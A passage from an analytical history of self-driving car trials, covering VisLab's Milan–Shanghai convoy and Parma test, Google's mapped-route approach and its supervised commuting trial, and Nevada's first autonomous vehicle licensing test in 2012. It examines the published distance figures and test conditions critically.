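The follower therefore uses its own sensors to refine the path. Its three-camera view is wide enough to keep the leader in sight round a tight bend, while the stereo cameras and laser scanners detect lane markings, obstacles and ditches. The computer plans a path that stays close to the leader's trail but avoids anything in the way. If a bend hides the leader, the follower can continue along the trail of positions or stay between the lane markings until the leader reappears.

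Following another van removes some of the hardest parts of driving. The follower never has to choose a road, and a van of the same size has just driven the path ahead. The follower still has to deal with anything that has changed since, such as a car cutting in between the two vans. The journey was therefore a hard test of perception and control, but it provided little evidence of how a van would manage alone.

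The original plan was more ambitious. In the paper they wrote before departure, Bertozzi and colleagues set the goal of a 13,000 km trip "with no human intervention", although they already expected people to define the lead vehicle's route and help it in critical situations. They expected the following vehicle to need no help.

### From Milan to Shanghai

The convoy left the cathedral square in Milan on 20 July 2010 and crossed Slovenia, Croatia, Serbia, Hungary, Ukraine, Russia and Kazakhstan before reaching China. Two vans drove while the other two recharged on a transporter with its own generator. Two trucks carried spare parts and a workshop, and four motor homes housed the crew.

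Conditions varied as much as the engineers had hoped. The vans drove through heavy traffic in Belgrade, Kiev and Moscow and a little snow in Siberia, and climbed to almost 3,000 metres in China. Between Kazakhstan and China they drove many kilometres on unpaved roads, avoiding large potholes in thick dust. One van needed a complete new set of batteries in Moscow. In the Russian city of Ufa, a policeman saw the vans moving around a pedestrian area with apparently nobody at the wheel. He wanted to issue a ticket but couldn't find a driver, and the researchers came over to explain.

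City traffic caused the most trouble. The team later reported that constant stopping and starting overheated the motor on the brake pedal and made it unreliable, that satellite reception was often weak, and that people sometimes had to drive even the follower by hand. Obeying the law could also be dangerous. Where other drivers overtook on the right, for example, a van that turned right normally risked a collision. The engineers concluded that an autonomous car would have to understand when local drivers broke the rules and adapt to them, which they could have learned very little about from BRAiVE's earlier demonstrations.

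The convoy reached Shanghai on 26 October. Both the leader and the follower drove autonomously on the last run, over the Nanpu Bridge and into heavy city traffic.

### What the distance figures mean

The route was more than 13,000 km long, and the vans drove 8,244 km of it autonomously, or a little over 60 per cent. The team later reported that the following van drove about 8,300 km autonomously, so the total seems to be for a van following another van. On some days the vans did not drive autonomously at all because of technical failures, border formalities and the deadline for reaching Shanghai.

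The results paper reports that this distance took 191 runs over 61 days, totaling 214 hours, with an average speed of 38.4 km/h and a top speed of 70.9 km/h. These figures are consistent, since 214 hours at 38.4 km/h comes to about 8,220 km.

The paper gives the average run as 77.0 km, which is inconsistent with the trial's other figures. At that average, 191 runs would total about 14,700 km in autonomous mode, more than the length of the whole route. Dividing the 8,244 km driven in autonomous mode by 191 gives about 43 km, which is the better figure for comparing this trial with others. The longest run, 96.7 km, was close to the limit of the batteries, so the higher average may include only runs that ended with an empty battery, but Bertozzi and colleagues do not explain it.

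Most runs ended because the battery was empty, and some because the convoy had reached a border. Even the 43 km figure therefore does not measure the distance between failures. The paper does not report how many takeovers happened during the runs, so it is unclear whether a 43 km run was completed without human help.

The recordings were arguably more useful to VisLab than the distance the vans covered. The vans saved about 40 terabytes of data from all their sensors, and the laboratory reserved 20,000 processing hours on Italy's largest supercomputer to run new versions of its software on the recordings. The engineers could, for example, try a new method of matching stereo images from a dusty road in China without going back there. Replaying the recordings can show whether new software would have detected a pothole, but it is less useful for judging a whole drive, because a van that steered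 differently would then have recorded different data.

### Preparing BRAiVE for Parma

For the Parma test, the engineers wanted BRAiVE to drive faster than the vans and without a lead vehicle, so they had to give the car its route in advance. They added notes to a map from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain. The computer used these notes, which covered guard rails among other features, to determine when to start looking for each feature.

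To plan the route, the software first reduced the map to roads and junctions, which cut the number of points by about 40 per cent. It then searched for the quickest way to the destination. It scored each stretch of road by its expected travel time plus a small fixed penalty to discourage pointless changes of road.

The engineers also fitted two better laser scanners at the front corners and a satellite receiver with a live correction signal. Separate computers handled the front, side and rear sensors, and a fourth combined their results and drove the car.

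Software that Broggi and colleagues call the World Perception Server combined the results. Like BMW's system, it merged lists of objects that other programs had already detected. A camera program and a laser program might both detect the same van, but their estimates of its centre would differ if the cameras saw its whole back and the laser detected only one corner. The server therefore tracked the two versions separately, each with its own Kalman filter, then merged them if the gap between their outlines was smaller than the uncertainty in their positions.

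Because the car was moving, the server kept the computers' clocks within a thousandth of a second of one another. A car at 70 km/h travels about 2 cm in that time. Each program had to send regular signals to show that it was still running. If these stopped, the server removed the program from its list to avoid waiting for data that would never come.

The server also applied common-sense rules. It classified any object in the same position as a guard rail as stationary and checked that traffic lights changed in the legal order of green, amber and red.

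### Choosing a manoeuvre and a path

BRAiVE had a fixed set of manoeuvres, including following satellite positions, keeping in lane, and handling roundabouts, T-junctions, traffic lights and motorway junctions. Each had a priority and conditions for starting and stopping. For example, following satellite positions could rank above lane keeping, but when reception failed, the computer switched to lane keeping without interruption.

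The manoeuvre set an ideal course through a series of "gates", points that the car had to pass at a given position, speed and angle. This part of the software ignored obstacles. A separate path planner handled them, choosing a new path roughly every 80 milliseconds. At 70 km/h, the car moved about 1.6 metres between plans.

The planner described each path by how sharply it curved:

x′ = cos θ(s), y′ = sin θ(s), θ′ = κ(s).

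Here s is the distance along the path, x and y are the car's position, θ is its heading and κ is the curvature. The dash means the change per metre driven. Once the planner has chosen κ, it can calculate the rest of the path. A curvature of zero gives a straight line, and a constant 0.02 per metre gives a circle with a radius of 50 metres.

There was not enough time to calculate every possible path from scratch, so the engineers had calculated a large set in advance, which took up as much as 6 gigabytes of memory. They sorted the paths by speed, because a curve that is comfortable at 15 km/h may be dangerous at 60 km/h. In each cycle, the planner compared a selection of suitable paths with a map on which obstacles and road edges had high scores. It checked seven points around the car's outline, picked the path with the lowest score and adjusted it to the car's exact speed and steering. If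 the first part of the previous path was still clear, the planner kept that part and changed only the rest, which stopped the car from switching abruptly between two equally good routes.

The planner then chose a speed by predicting where moving vehicles would be at each moment and looking for a combination of speeds that would keep BRAiVE out of those places at those times. It gave priority to speeds at or below 80 per cent of the speed limit but could go up to the limit.

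### One roundabout

When the enriched map shows a small roundabout ahead, BRAiVE's computer selects the roundabout manoeuvre. The car slows down and stops completely at the entrance, even if the road is empty. VisLab's *Proud Car Test 2013* describes this as a conservative way of handling both roundabouts and merges.

Traffic on an Italian roundabout comes from the left. The laser scanners at BRAiVE's front corners looked for vehicles up to about 20 metres away, and BRAiVE waited when they detected one. But a scanner could detect an approaching car, lose it for a moment and then find it again. If BRAiVE had pulled out after a single empty scan, it could have driven into the path of a car that was still there.

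The engineers solved this with a delay. After detecting a moving vehicle, BRAiVE waits at the entrance until it has detected none for 800 milliseconds. If a vehicle disappears for 300 milliseconds and then reappears, the wait starts again. BRAiVE makes a new plan every 80 milliseconds, so the roundabout has to look clear for about ten cycles in a row. The car then drives in and follows its planned path to the exit.

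The delay deals with flickering but not with the scanners' short range. A car doing 30 km/h takes 2.4 seconds to cover 20 metres, which gives BRAiVE a little time to get moving. At 50 km/h it takes only 1.4 seconds, and the driver of a car just out of range when BRAiVE starts would probably have to brake. Broggi told Imaging and Machine Vision Europe that BRAiVE also couldn't handle large roundabouts, with up to three lanes, because it could see only 110 of the 180 degrees it needed to see on its left-hand side.

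### The drive on 12 July 2013

BRAiVE left the campus at 11 a.m. on a Friday, with other traffic on the road. Someone on board could intervene, although VisLab's accounts differ on whether anybody sat in the driver's seat. Broggi and colleagues report that the car finished the route without human intervention.

The route was 13 km long, and 10.6 km of it was highway, mainly Parma's ring road, where BRAiVE drove at 60 to 70 km/h. Another 1.7 km was urban, and this short section contained much of what made the test difficult. The remaining 0.7 km was rural. Imaging and Machine Vision Europe gave a total of about 30 km, but the paper's figure is more reliable because its three sections add up to 13 km. More than four-fifths of the distance was on roads with no pedestrian crossings or traffic lights, although the engineers named the test after urban driving.

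BRAiVE used satellite positioning for less than half the distance and relied on lane markings and barriers for the rest. This was typical, as the signal had been missing or imprecise for 40 to 50 per cent of the way in rehearsals. The result supports VisLab's approach, since a car that depended on satellite positioning alone could not have finished the route.

The drive is weaker evidence that a car can manage with a simple map. BRAiVE's cameras could find stop lines and pedestrian crossings only up to 15 metres ahead, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about a second, so with cameras alone it would often have noticed a crossing too late. The engineers therefore used the car's position and features that people had added to the map to predict markings up to 50 metres ahead, and confirmed them with the cameras at close range. The map also kept false traffic-light detections rare, because the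 software looked for lights only where the map showed one.

### Where the sensors fell short

Most of the published results are qualitative. The engineers replayed recordings of the route and judged whether the software had found the right things. The rear-facing cameras, used to check for traffic when BRAiVE joined a highway, detected more than 90 per cent of vehicles in time. Their guaranteed range was 35 metres, which Broggi and colleagues admit might not be enough to complete the manoeuvre. If BRAiVE had stopped before merging, a car approaching at 90 km/h would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds.

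With sunlight behind an approaching vehicle, the rate of correct detections could fall below 50 per cent, and traffic-light detection became extremely weak when the sun shone straight into the camera. The test took place at 11 o'clock in July, when the high sun made conditions easier for the cameras than on a drive towards a setting sun. Templeton noted that strong overhead sun makes things easy to see but casts harsh shadows.

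The software also could not reliably follow lane markings on the approach to curves with a radius under 50 metres, because too little of the marking was in view, even with wider lenses. The World Perception Server could misidentify a building or guard rail at the edge of its view as a vehicle travelling alongside at the same speed.

VisLab had developed a camera program to detect vehicles when merging at a junction, but switched it off for the final drive because the team had not fully tested it. The successful run therefore provides no evidence about that program, or about driving in bad weather, since BRAiVE met no rain, fog or snow. VisLab also lists roadworks and multiple traffic lights among the situations that the car could not yet handle well.

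If a sensor or computer failed, BRAiVE could detect the fault and warn the driver, but it had no backup and would not pull over or brake by itself. The engineers said they had built it as a test bed, not a product, and had made no effort to protect it against failures or cyber attacks. A person therefore had to be ready to act, so the Parma drive was not a trial of a car that could operate without one.

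Broggi and colleagues called the test a great success but wrote that it was "not intended to be a demonstration that autonomous driving has been solved". They saw it as a step towards wider use. The remaining tasks they listed included driving at a more natural speed, because BRAiVE had performed its most complicated manoeuvres more slowly than people usually do. They also questioned their reliance on precise satellite positioning and thought a car that could locate itself with cameras might not need it. VisLab was already working on another prototype, with enough pairs of cameras to cover every direction.

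## How Google moved from motorways to city streets

Google's cars already worked without the precise satellite positioning that VisLab hoped to drop. They used an expensive laser scanner and a detailed map of every road they drove. The team first used this method on a set of chosen routes, then on motorways and, from about 2013, mainly on city streets. During this period, it stopped assuming that an ordinary person in the driver's seat could take over whenever the computer needed help.

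### The 1,000-mile goal

In early 2009 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the new team to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without the driver taking over. According to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), the team finished the first route by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010. The team also had to drive 100,000 miles on public roads. It met both goals within 18 months, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's profile of Chris Urmson.

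The route from Santa Barbara to Hollywood was about 100 miles long and took two and a half hours, according to a Waymo video caption republished in Self Driving Cars 360's *(video) Part of our 1,000+ mile challenge*. The car averaged about 40 mph, so it must have spent much of the drive on slower roads or in slow traffic. The Los Gatos to Carmel route was about 82 miles long, according to another caption on Self Driving Cars 360, so 100 miles was only an approximate length for the routes.

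The ten drives without a takeover are weaker evidence of the car's reliability if the team needed many attempts, and Waymo does not say how many it needed. A car that needs a takeover every 50 miles on average, at random points, will still finish about one 100-mile drive in seven without any. A team could therefore complete all ten routes in roughly 75 attempts with a car that was far from ready to drive unsupervised. Waymo now treats these drives as the easy part and calls scaling up to millions of safe rides the real challenge.

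The goal also helps explain the 1,000 miles without human intervention that the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute reported in 2010. This was more likely the sum of the ten routes than a single trip, which is how Templeton interpreted it in a comment under *Google robocar breakthrough*.

### The car and its sensors

*Look, No Hands* (Naone, 2011) describes a fleet of seven modified Toyota Priuses and an Audi TT. The lidar on the roof turned about ten times a second and covered a circle of roughly 70 metres around the car. Google engineer Andrew Chatham told a conference that each turn produced 100,000 points, accurate to 5 cm (Edge, 2013, *ELC*).

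At 65 mph a car covers 70 metres in about two and a half seconds, which leaves little time to react to a stationary queue. Google therefore added four radars, which were less precise but had a longer range and could detect vehicles hidden behind others. A camera near the rear-view mirror read traffic lights. Gyroscopes, satellite positioning and a sensor on the left rear wheel tracked the car's movement.

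A very simple computer controlled the brakes, steering and accelerator, while a much more powerful one running Linux processed the sensor data and decided how to drive. The team stored the data from every journey and replayed it whenever somebody changed the software, to check that the change had not broken anything.

The safety driver could take over by pressing a red button, turning the steering wheel slightly or tapping the brake. A second person on board monitored the system.

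### Driving the road before the computer does

Google wanted the benefits of roads with built-in guidance without rebuilding any roads, so it put the guidance in a map. Chatham called this "virtual infrastructure".

A person first drove the route one or more times in a car with the full set of sensors. Computers and staff then went through the recordings metre by metre, marking features such as traffic lights, stop signs, crossings and driveways. Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016) adds that the map included the height of kerbs and the width of junctions. When the car later drove itself along the route, its computer compared live lidar data with the recorded version.

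The comparison first gives the car's position. Satellite positioning alone was accurate to about 5 metres on a good day and 30 metres at other times, according to Chatham, so it could not show which lane the car was in. If the computer's estimate puts the car 40 cm too far to the left, every kerb, pole and wall the lidar measures appears 40 cm to the left of its place on the map. The software can then shift its estimate until they line up. Google reported an accuracy of 10 cm with this method. Because the method uses the whole scene, it also works where lane markings are missing, which had been a serious problem for VisLab's ARGO.

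The comparison also separates moving objects from fixed ones. Once the software has lined up the live data with the map, it can distinguish a pedestrian from the lamp post beside them because only the lamp post is on the map. In his IEEE Spectrum report on a 2011 talk by Thrun and Urmson, republished by Green Car Reports, Erico Guizzo mentions this as a useful way to tell pedestrians from poles and mailboxes. The computer can then devote more processing to things that might move into the car's path.

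### A left turn and a four-way stop

One of the videos from that talk shows the car turning left at traffic lights. The map gives the computer the position of the lights before the car arrives, so the camera software only has to work out their colour. The car stops at red and starts its turn when the lights change to green, but the sensors detect people on the crossing. The computer holds the car back until they have passed, and then again for a man who decides to cross at the last moment.

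Oncoming traffic makes a left turn much harder. A vehicle approaching at 50 mph covers the lidar's 70-metre range in about three seconds, so the computer has to rely on longer-range sensors to judge whether there is time to cross. MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (2014) reports doubts from several researchers, including John Leonard, a robotics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who questioned whether the sensors of the time could handle a left turn into fast-moving traffic.

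At an American four-way stop, every driver has to stop, and whoever arrived first goes first. The rule is simple to program, but Chatham said nobody follows it. A car that waits for its turn may never get one, so Google's engineers programmed the car to edge forward when other drivers failed to give way. Urmson said in 2011 that it could not drive in the real world without this behaviour. *Google: Driverless cars are mastering city streets* (2014), a news report, said the cars still sometimes sat at four-way stops while others edged out in front of them.

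### When the road no longer matches the map

In Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* (2011), Urmson said mapping was a way to "bootstrap some common sense into the car". But he said the car would probably get confused if the authorities repainted a road so that everybody drove half a lane further left, while the kerbs and buildings stayed where they were. Nearly everything except the lanes would still match the map.

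By 2014 the team had solved some of these problems. The cars could recognise almost all stop signs missing from the map, a feature Google had added because of temporary signs at roadworks. At a complicated unmapped junction, the car might resort to driving very slowly and cautiously. New traffic lights were more dangerous, because the software would not recognise that the car had to obey them. Google said the car would still slow down or stop for any traffic or obstacle in its path. This gives some protection, but a car that enters a junction on red can detect crossing traffic too late to avoid it.

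Leonard admired the results but objected that driving with a prepared map was "very different than turning a robot loose" with little prior information. His own research was on building a map while driving. Broggi, whose team at VisLab had chosen a much simpler map, also worried about what Google's cars would do on a route that had changed.

Mapping enough roads was another difficulty. In August 2014 Google had prepared maps for only a few thousand of the millions of miles of road in the United States. Lee Gomes wrote in a Slate article, quoted by Boing Boing (2014) that October, that Google had not yet started work on keeping the maps up to date. Yet MIT Technology Review had reported in August that cars already alerted Google's mapping team to unexpected signs and poles. Probably the alerts worked for the small area the fleet covered, and nobody had yet built a system for the whole country.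 In March 2016 Google explained that the mapping team could quickly update the map after such an alert and share the change with every car.

This arrangement works best when many cars keep driving the same few streets, because one of them will soon come across any change. It suited Google's fleet, which mostly drove around the company's headquarters in Mountain View. The cost of mapping would be much harder to justify for privately owned cars like BMW's, which customers would expect to take anywhere.

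### From motorways to streets

After the ten routes, the team concentrated on motorways for a couple of years because they seemed a simpler problem. In August 2012, Google's *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* reported that the cars had completed more than 300,000 miles of testing, with about a dozen on the road at any time and no accidents under computer control. The team had added the Lexus RX450h, and its members were about to start commuting in the cars alone instead of in pairs. Google said the cars still had to master snow and temporary construction signals.

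Chatham said in 2013 that once the computer has a good model of its surroundings, driving largely comes down to two rules. The car should stay near the centre of its lane unless something is in the way, and it should not go faster than the vehicle in front. These rules cover much of motorway driving, where all the traffic travels in the same direction. Even there the team met awkward cases. In California, for example, motorcycles often ride between two lines of cars, which the sensors could misread.

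Google shifted its focus to city streets in about spring 2013. Google's *The latest chapter for the self-driving car*, from April 2014, reported that the team had spent the past year on city streets and had now driven nearly 700,000 miles in autonomous mode. Only somewhat more than 10,000 of those miles were on city streets, according to *Google: Driverless cars are mastering city streets*, and Urmson said a more exact figure would not be easy to calculate. If the figure is roughly right, under 2 per cent of the total came from the kind of driving Google now considered most important.

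In an IEEE Spectrum article that KAIST reposted, Urmson called local routes "100 times more difficult than freeway driving". The number is a figure of speech, but he explained the difficulty in his 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*. The 2009 software needed only a geometric picture of the road, with the car in the middle and boxes for the other vehicles. On city streets, the computer also had to recognise what each object was. A school bus and a lorry may be the same size, but drivers must treat them differently.

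The software also had to predict what each object would do next. The team used recordings of hundreds of thousands of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to model how each kind of road user normally moves. Urmson gave the example of a car waiting at a red light while a cyclist approached from the side. The cyclist's light turned red and the car's turned green, but the lidar had already detected the bicycle and the software predicted that it would keep going, so the car waited. Drivers in the next lane pulled forward, and the cyclist had to swerve round them.

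Google chose these videos, which show what the system could do at its best but not how often its predictions were wrong. Urmson was frank about the remaining gaps. In 2014 the cars still needed human help to turn right on a red light, drive in rain or fog, and understand other drivers' gestures when merging. They could not detect potholes. They also could not tell a rock from a crumpled piece of paper, so they tried to drive round either one.

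The cars were particularly inconsistent at recognising people's signals. Google's April post said the software could detect a stop sign held by a crossing guard. In 99% Invisible's *Johnnycab (Automation Paradox, pt. 2)*, the reporter Steve Henn describes a later ride he took in which the car braked sharply for a construction worker's handheld stop sign that everyone on board had missed. But in August 2014 Urmson agreed that the car would not notice a police officer at the roadside frantically waving for traffic to stop. The system detected pedestrians only as moving, column-shaped objects, so it could not recognise the officer's gestures.

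### The employees who stopped watching the road

While its cars were still driving mainly on motorways, Google considered selling a system that would drive there under human supervision. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said the company had seen this as a quick way to reach the market, according to Gulf Times' *Google ditches autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. The team decided to test the system on people outside the project.

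Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how Google lent Lexuses to employees who volunteered to commute in them in autumn 2012. The volunteers drove to the motorway and merged manually, then settled into a single lane and switched on autonomous mode. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew that cameras were filming them. Urmson said in his talk that 100 employees took part, each after two hours of training.

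The volunteers loved the car. One, a Porsche driver, called the idea stupid on the first day but ended up wanting everyone to have such a car. Others found that they got home less tired. But the recordings alarmed the team. One man, travelling at 65 mph, noticed that his phone was running low, turned round to search the back of the car for his laptop and a cable, and plugged the phone in. Dave (2017) reported in the Reuters article *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that Krafcik later described people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph.

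Google's 2015 post dates the start of the trial to autumn 2012, while Urmson and the Reuters reports give 2013, so it may have spanned both years. CleanTechnica quoted Krafcik as saying that a couple of days after the napping incident, the company decided to work only on cars that needed no human intervention. The public did not hear of the decision until May 2014.

Google has not published how many lapses there were or how long the volunteers took to regain control, but it cited other research on how long drivers take. A study at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that drivers needed between five and eight seconds to take over safely, and in a study by the American road safety agency NHTSA some took up to 17 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels about 230 metres in eight seconds and nearly 500 metres in 17. Even after taking the wheel, a driver who has been looking at a phone may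 not know what is happening around the car.

The trial is good evidence that people who had promised to watch the road, and who knew they were on camera, still stopped watching once the car had driven well for a while. Google's account is more credible because it went against the company's commercial interest, as Google gave up a product that its testers liked. The trial is weaker evidence that no supervised system can work, because the published accounts describe no serious attempt to keep the volunteers' attention, such as an alarm that sounds when the driver looks away.

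### The case for going gradually

Most carmakers instead favoured gradual automation. Continental's chief executive called automation a gradual process when the company partnered with BMW, and Nissan also moved towards this approach. In 2013 Nissan predicted that it would be selling self-driving cars by 2020, but the following year it said that its cars would by then handle selected tasks such as parking and motorway driving, according to MIT Technology Review.

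The basic argument is that a driver can handle whatever the computer cannot, so a carmaker can sell a useful system long before it has solved every problem. Urmson (2015), in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, accepted that this route needs a smaller technical step and could save many lives. In his TED talk, he imagined automatic braking that prevented half of the crashes human drivers fail to avoid, which would mean about 17,000 fewer deaths a year in the United States.

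Raj Rajkumar, a former colleague of Urmson's at Carnegie Mellon who also ran a self-driving car company, expected the gradual route to end in full automation. Cars already had cruise control that adjusted their speed to the traffic. Next they would steer themselves on motorways, then handle traffic jams, and so on until the computer could manage every situation. He thought this would take 10 to 20 years and that the last step would be so small that people would barely notice it. His own test car monitored the driver's eyes and beeped if they wandered from the road.

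Nadine Sarter, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, argued that designers should make automation a "team player" and that somebody in the car should still at least be able to intervene.

Urmson replied that expecting driver assistance to turn into a self-driving car was like expecting to fly by practising jumping. Besides the commuting trial, he gave two technical reasons, one of them a calculation. A human driver makes a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, so an assistance system has to step in about that often. A self-driving computer makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 per mile, which is 100 million over the same distance. He concluded that a self-driving system has to get things right 100 million times as often.

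This exaggerates the gap. Most of those decisions are easy, and the computer can correct a poor one a tenth of a second later. An assistance system also has to decide continuously whether to brake, even if it almost never does.

Urmson's other reason is more convincing. Nobody will buy a car that keeps braking needlessly, so an assistance system has to do nothing when it cannot tell whether a pedestrian will step into the road. A self-driving car can respond to that uncertainty by slowing down early and checking again, which is hard to build into a system that only steps in during an emergency.

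The dispute is largely about whether a carmaker can keep drivers attentive while the computer does most of the driving. Early evidence from customers' cars was not encouraging. In 2017 the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the design of Tesla's system had let a driver rely on it too much and stop paying attention for long periods, Just Auto reported. The finding concerned one company's design and did not settle whether closer monitoring would have been enough to keep the driver attentive.

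Google's approach was also gradual. Carmakers limited the tasks they gave the computer but let the customer drive anywhere. Google wanted the computer to do all the driving, but only at low speed and on streets it had already mapped.

### A car without a steering wheel

In May 2014, Google announced a small electric car with no steering wheel or pedals. It had two seats, a space for luggage, buttons to start and stop, and a screen showing the route. According to Netimperative, Brin said Google could do a better job by building a new vehicle than by adapting an existing one.

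Google designed several features to reduce the harm if the computer made a mistake. It capped the speed at 25 mph. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph has about half as much as the same car at 35 mph, and about a seventh as much as at 65 mph. Google also gave the car a foam-like front in case it hit a pedestrian. The company said the sensors had no blind spots and could detect objects more than two football fields (about 180 metres) away. The car would take 16 seconds to cover that distance at its top speed.

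Passengers could press one button to have the car pull over and another to stop it in an emergency. Urmson compared the second to the red button in a lift. Neither button let passengers steer round an obstacle, so the computer had to be able to stop the car safely by itself. Urmson imagined that a car that broke down would pull over and a second car would collect its passengers.

The prototypes that Google tested on public roads had manual controls. California allowed autonomous cars on its roads only if a person could drive them, and the state was still writing rules for cars without a driver. Associated Press' *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car* (2014) gave summer 2015 as the date for finishing the rules. In any case, Google had planned from the start to have safety drivers test early versions with manual controls. The vehicles were new and their software still had known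 gaps, so a person needed some way to intervene.

Urmson (2015), in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*, announced that a few of the prototypes would start driving in Mountain View that summer, with safety drivers and a removable steering wheel and pedals. The prototypes ran the same software as Google's Lexuses. Among other things, the team wanted to learn where a car should stop if roadworks or traffic blocked its exact destination. A driverless car needs a rule for this choice, which a human driver would normally make without thinking.

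Google was again relying on people to take over, but these were safety drivers, whose job was to watch the system. The commuting trial, in which people had used the system to get to work, had convinced Google that it could not expect customers to do that job.

### Testing on city streets from 2015

Google's cars passed one million autonomous miles in June 2015, VentureBeat reported. At the end of that year, the company gave what Waymo calls the first truly self-driving ride on public roads. By January 2016, it had 22 Lexuses and 33 of the small prototypes on the streets of Mountain View and Austin, Texas, according to a monthly report from Google (2016). The fleet had also covered nearly a million miles in manual mode by then.

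| Date | Total miles in autonomous mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Over 140,000, with occasional human help | Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute |
| August 2012 | Over 300,000 | Google |
| April 2014 | Nearly 700,000 | Google |
| June 2015 | Over 1 million | VentureBeat |
| January 2016 | 1,419,672 | Google |
| October 2016 | 2 million | Fortune |

Waymo's *A record month in miles* (2016) reports that 58 vehicles drove 126,000 miles in autonomous mode in August 2016, almost as many as the whole project had driven by October 2010. Nearly all the testing that year was on complex urban or suburban streets, according to Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning*.

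When Google announced its two-millionth mile, Fortune (2016) reported that 90 per cent of the total had been on city streets. This appears inconsistent with the earlier figures. If only a little over 10,000 of the first 700,000 miles were on city streets, the share could not have exceeded about two-thirds, even if every later mile was driven there. Either the 90 per cent covered only recent driving, or Google was now counting many more roads as city streets. Google did shift towards city driving, but the two million miles included far more motorway driving than the announcement suggested.

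## Choosing the route, the conditions and who can take over

Google decided where its cars built up their mileage, and it also chose much of the test when a state first examined one of them on open roads. On 1 May 2012, officials from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rode 22 km around Las Vegas in a self-driving Prius and gave the car a pass. The journalist Mark Harris obtained the driving log and related e-mails under freedom of information law and published details from them in 2014 in *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. These details show who set each condition and what the examiners noticed.

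### Nevada's law

Google began lobbying Nevada shortly after making its project public in 2010, according to Scientific American's *Google Is My Pilot*. In July 2011 Governor Brian Sandoval and other officials rode in one of Google's cars in Carson City. Nevada became the first US state to legalise self-driving cars that year, and by early 2012 its DMV was working on a licensing procedure, according to Lake Tahoe News' *Nevada creates rules for self-driving vehicles* (2012). Harris told Knight Science Journalism (2014) that Nevada had accepted a lot of input from Google on its rules and expected economic benefits in return.

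An applicant had to prove that its car had already driven 16,000 km. It also had to submit a full description of the technology, a safety plan, and a plan for hiring and training test drivers. A DMV committee also looked at how Google would report accidents, according to Automotive Fleet's *Nevada DMV Issues Autonomous Vehicle Testing License to Google* (2012). KQED's *Nevada Approves License For Google to Test Self-Driving Cars on Public Streets*, an AP report, states that every test car had to carry two people, one behind the wheel and one watching a screen that showed the planned route and any hazards.

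The licence therefore covered only supervised testing. To grant it, the DMV mainly had to judge whether a trained driver could keep the car safe, which is much easier than judging whether the car would be safe without one.

### A route that Google had already mapped

Google had mapped the area and chosen the route, and the DMV agreed to it. Chris Urmson sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, with Anthony Levandowski beside him. The two examiners sat in the back. They were Bruce Breslow, then head of the DMV, and Nancy Wojcik, who was in charge of testing and licensing.

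Letting Google map the area was reasonable because the car depended on a detailed map. But a company that chooses the exact streets can also test them beforehand and avoid difficult junctions. Harris reports that Google chose the route, but not that it did either of these things.

Other organisers have not let teams choose the route. Broggi and colleagues describe a Chinese competition, the Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge, whose organisers kept the 2011 course secret and designed it so that no car could finish by relying on satellite positioning alone. A year earlier they had banned satellite positioning altogether. A completely secret route would have ruled out Google's car, but the DMV could have asked Google to name an area it had mapped and then picked the streets on the day. A pass would then have been evidence about the whole area rather than a single route.

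The route also left out several kinds of road. The examiners marked on their form that they had not tested the car at roundabouts, and Harris reports similar marks for railway crossings, unpaved roads, school zones and shopping centres. Google had told the DMV that its policy was for a person to take over at railway crossings without signals. It called roundabouts particularly challenging because many drivers don't know the rules. Breslow wrote to colleagues that the DMV "can't fail an applicant for not being able to navigate a traffic circle" if the applicant said its vehicle could not do it yet.

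Yet Google also assured Nevada in writing that its cars could operate safely at roundabouts and on other features missing from the test. If they could, there was little reason to leave roundabouts out, and doing so left the DMV with only Google's assurance about something it could have checked on the road.

### Weather and time of day

Before the test, Google told the DMV that its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog, and that it was hard to predict whether there would be rain or heavy crosswinds during the drive. But the weather was fairly easy to predict, since Las Vegas in May has an average temperature of 31 °C and almost no chance of rain or fog.

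Google assured Nevada in writing that its cars had handled rain well in California. Two years later, Urmson acknowledged that they still needed human help in rain. Both statements could be true, because a car may manage a light shower but fail in a downpour. The DMV could not learn from a dry test in Las Vegas how much rain the cars could handle.

The time of day can matter as much as the weather. BRAiVE's test in Parma took place under a high sun, which suited its cameras.

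### What the examiners recorded

The DMV's form listed common traffic situations. For each one, the examiners marked whether the car had driven itself, needed some help from Urmson or handed over control completely. They also recorded which situations the car had faced. Harris's account of the log gives these results:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Four-way stops near the Strip and the convention centre | The car negotiated them |
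| Pedestrians and crossings | The car stopped for people; Breslow called it "extra cautious" at crossings |
| Traffic lights | "Perhaps overly cautious" on the approach to some lights |
| Joining a freeway | The car merged smoothly and reached the speed limit |
| A bicycle weaving in front | The car dropped back, then passed safely |
| A pedestrian running across the street | The car anticipated the movement |
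| Construction work partly blocking the road | The car switched between autonomous and manual mode and braked to a halt; Urmson took over |
| Some turns | The car needed help from the driver |
| Roundabouts | Not tested |

The cyclist and the running pedestrian are among the most useful entries, because Google could hardly have planned for them when it chose the route. The car handled both well. The construction work is just as informative, because a road under construction no longer matches its map, and the car met one within 22 km even though Google had chosen the route.

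Harris counts two occasions on which Google's engineers had to take control, but Wojcik refers to help with turns in the plural, so the true number may be higher. Wojcik also did not record the circumstances, so it is unclear whether Urmson prevented a collision or merely hurried the car through a busy junction.

After the car drove again in Carson City, a DMV committee approved the country's first licence for testing self-driving vehicles. On 4 May the Prius received red number plates reading AU-001.

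### Whether the car deserved to pass

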